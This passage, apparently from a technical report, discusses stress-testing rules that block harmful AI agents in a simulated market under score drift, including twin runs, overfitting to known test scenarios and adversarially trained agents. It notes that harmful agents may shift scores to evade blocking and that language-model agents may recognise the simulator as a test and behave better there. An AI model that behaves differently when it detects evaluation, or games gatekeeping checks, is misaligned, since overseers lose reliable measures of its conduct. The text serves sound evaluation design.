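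Each drift size also needs a twin run with the same scores but different outcomes. From round 251, the simulator ignores which agents are harmful and decides each job's outcome at random, using the chance of harm that a job with that score had before the drift. At a drift of 1, this roughly doubles the share of harmful jobs, to about a fifth. The best threshold is still 1.49. A rule that subtracts any rise in the average score would do well in the original run and badly in its twin. Only the cost condition applies to the twin, because at a drift of 1 even the ideal threshold would block about a fifth of the harmless jobs on model A.

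The first five result columns below are for a drift of 1. The last column is for the smallest tested drift at which the rule fails either the original run or its twin.

| Rule | Cost above ideal | Harmful jobs let through | Detection delay | Recovery time | Highest false alarm rate (A, B) | Breaks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | | | | | | |
| Scheduled | | | | | | |
| Triggered | | | | | | |
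| Ideal | | | | | | |

The 20% margins and the requirement to pass in 95 of 100 seeds are conventions, and an operator should replace them with limits based on the harm a failure could cause. Passing in 95 of 100 seeds is also consistent with a true failure rate of about 10%. The operator of a payment market might want a thousand seeds and a stricter limit.

The test could add response shift by having harmful agents lower their score by 0.05 each time the rule blocks them, up to a total reduction of 1. Running this with and without the drift would show whether a rule that works under each problem separately also works when both occur together.

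### Can a rule learn the test?

A test suite contains a fixed set of scenarios, so a developer who knows them can tune an update rule until it passes them all. The rule may then fail on a drift that the suite doesn't contain, just as a threshold tuned on old data can fail when the data changes. The Concordia participants scored lower on hidden scenarios, which suggests that this happens even when developers know a hidden test is coming.

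Hidden scenarios help, but they become less useful with repeated testing. Developers learn something about them from every pass or fail, and a developer who submits enough worthless rules will eventually see one pass by luck. The organisers should therefore limit submissions, and publish and replace the hidden scenarios after each round of testing. Melting Pot creates new scenarios by describing the behaviour wanted from a background agent, training an agent to produce it and checking the result against other agents. Real incidents, such as an unexpected model update or a new form of cheating on a marketplace, can also become scenarios.

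A second reply is to let the opponents adapt. Casper and Mindermann's report cites work from the US government's AI standards centre that found defences that resist known attacks can still fail against new ones. Testers could train harmful agents in the simulator against each submitted rule, so that developers have no fixed list of attacks to memorise. But a rule that survives has only beaten the opponents trained against it, which may not be the strongest possible. Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiter" agents directly on individual test scenarios to estimate the best possible score, and in several games other agents scored higher. Language-model agents may also recognise the simulator as a test and behave better than they would in a real market.

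Reporting the drift size at which a rule breaks, instead of a pass mark, reduces the damage from overfitting. If a rule breaks at 1.5 standard deviations, an operator can judge its safety margin by comparing that figure with shifts seen in practice, such as the half to one standard deviation that Tehabsim and colleagues' results implied. A rule that breaks at 0.5 would be a poor choice for shifts of that size, whatever its average test score.

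The breaking point still applies only to the directions of drift that the designers thought to test. In this design, every harmful job counts towards the cost, and random audits find harm without error. If agents started to leak data in a way that auditors couldn't recognise, the test would not reveal the problem, even with a larger drift size or more seeds. The designers would first have to add that harm to the simulator, which they could do only if somebody had thought of it or found it in a real market.
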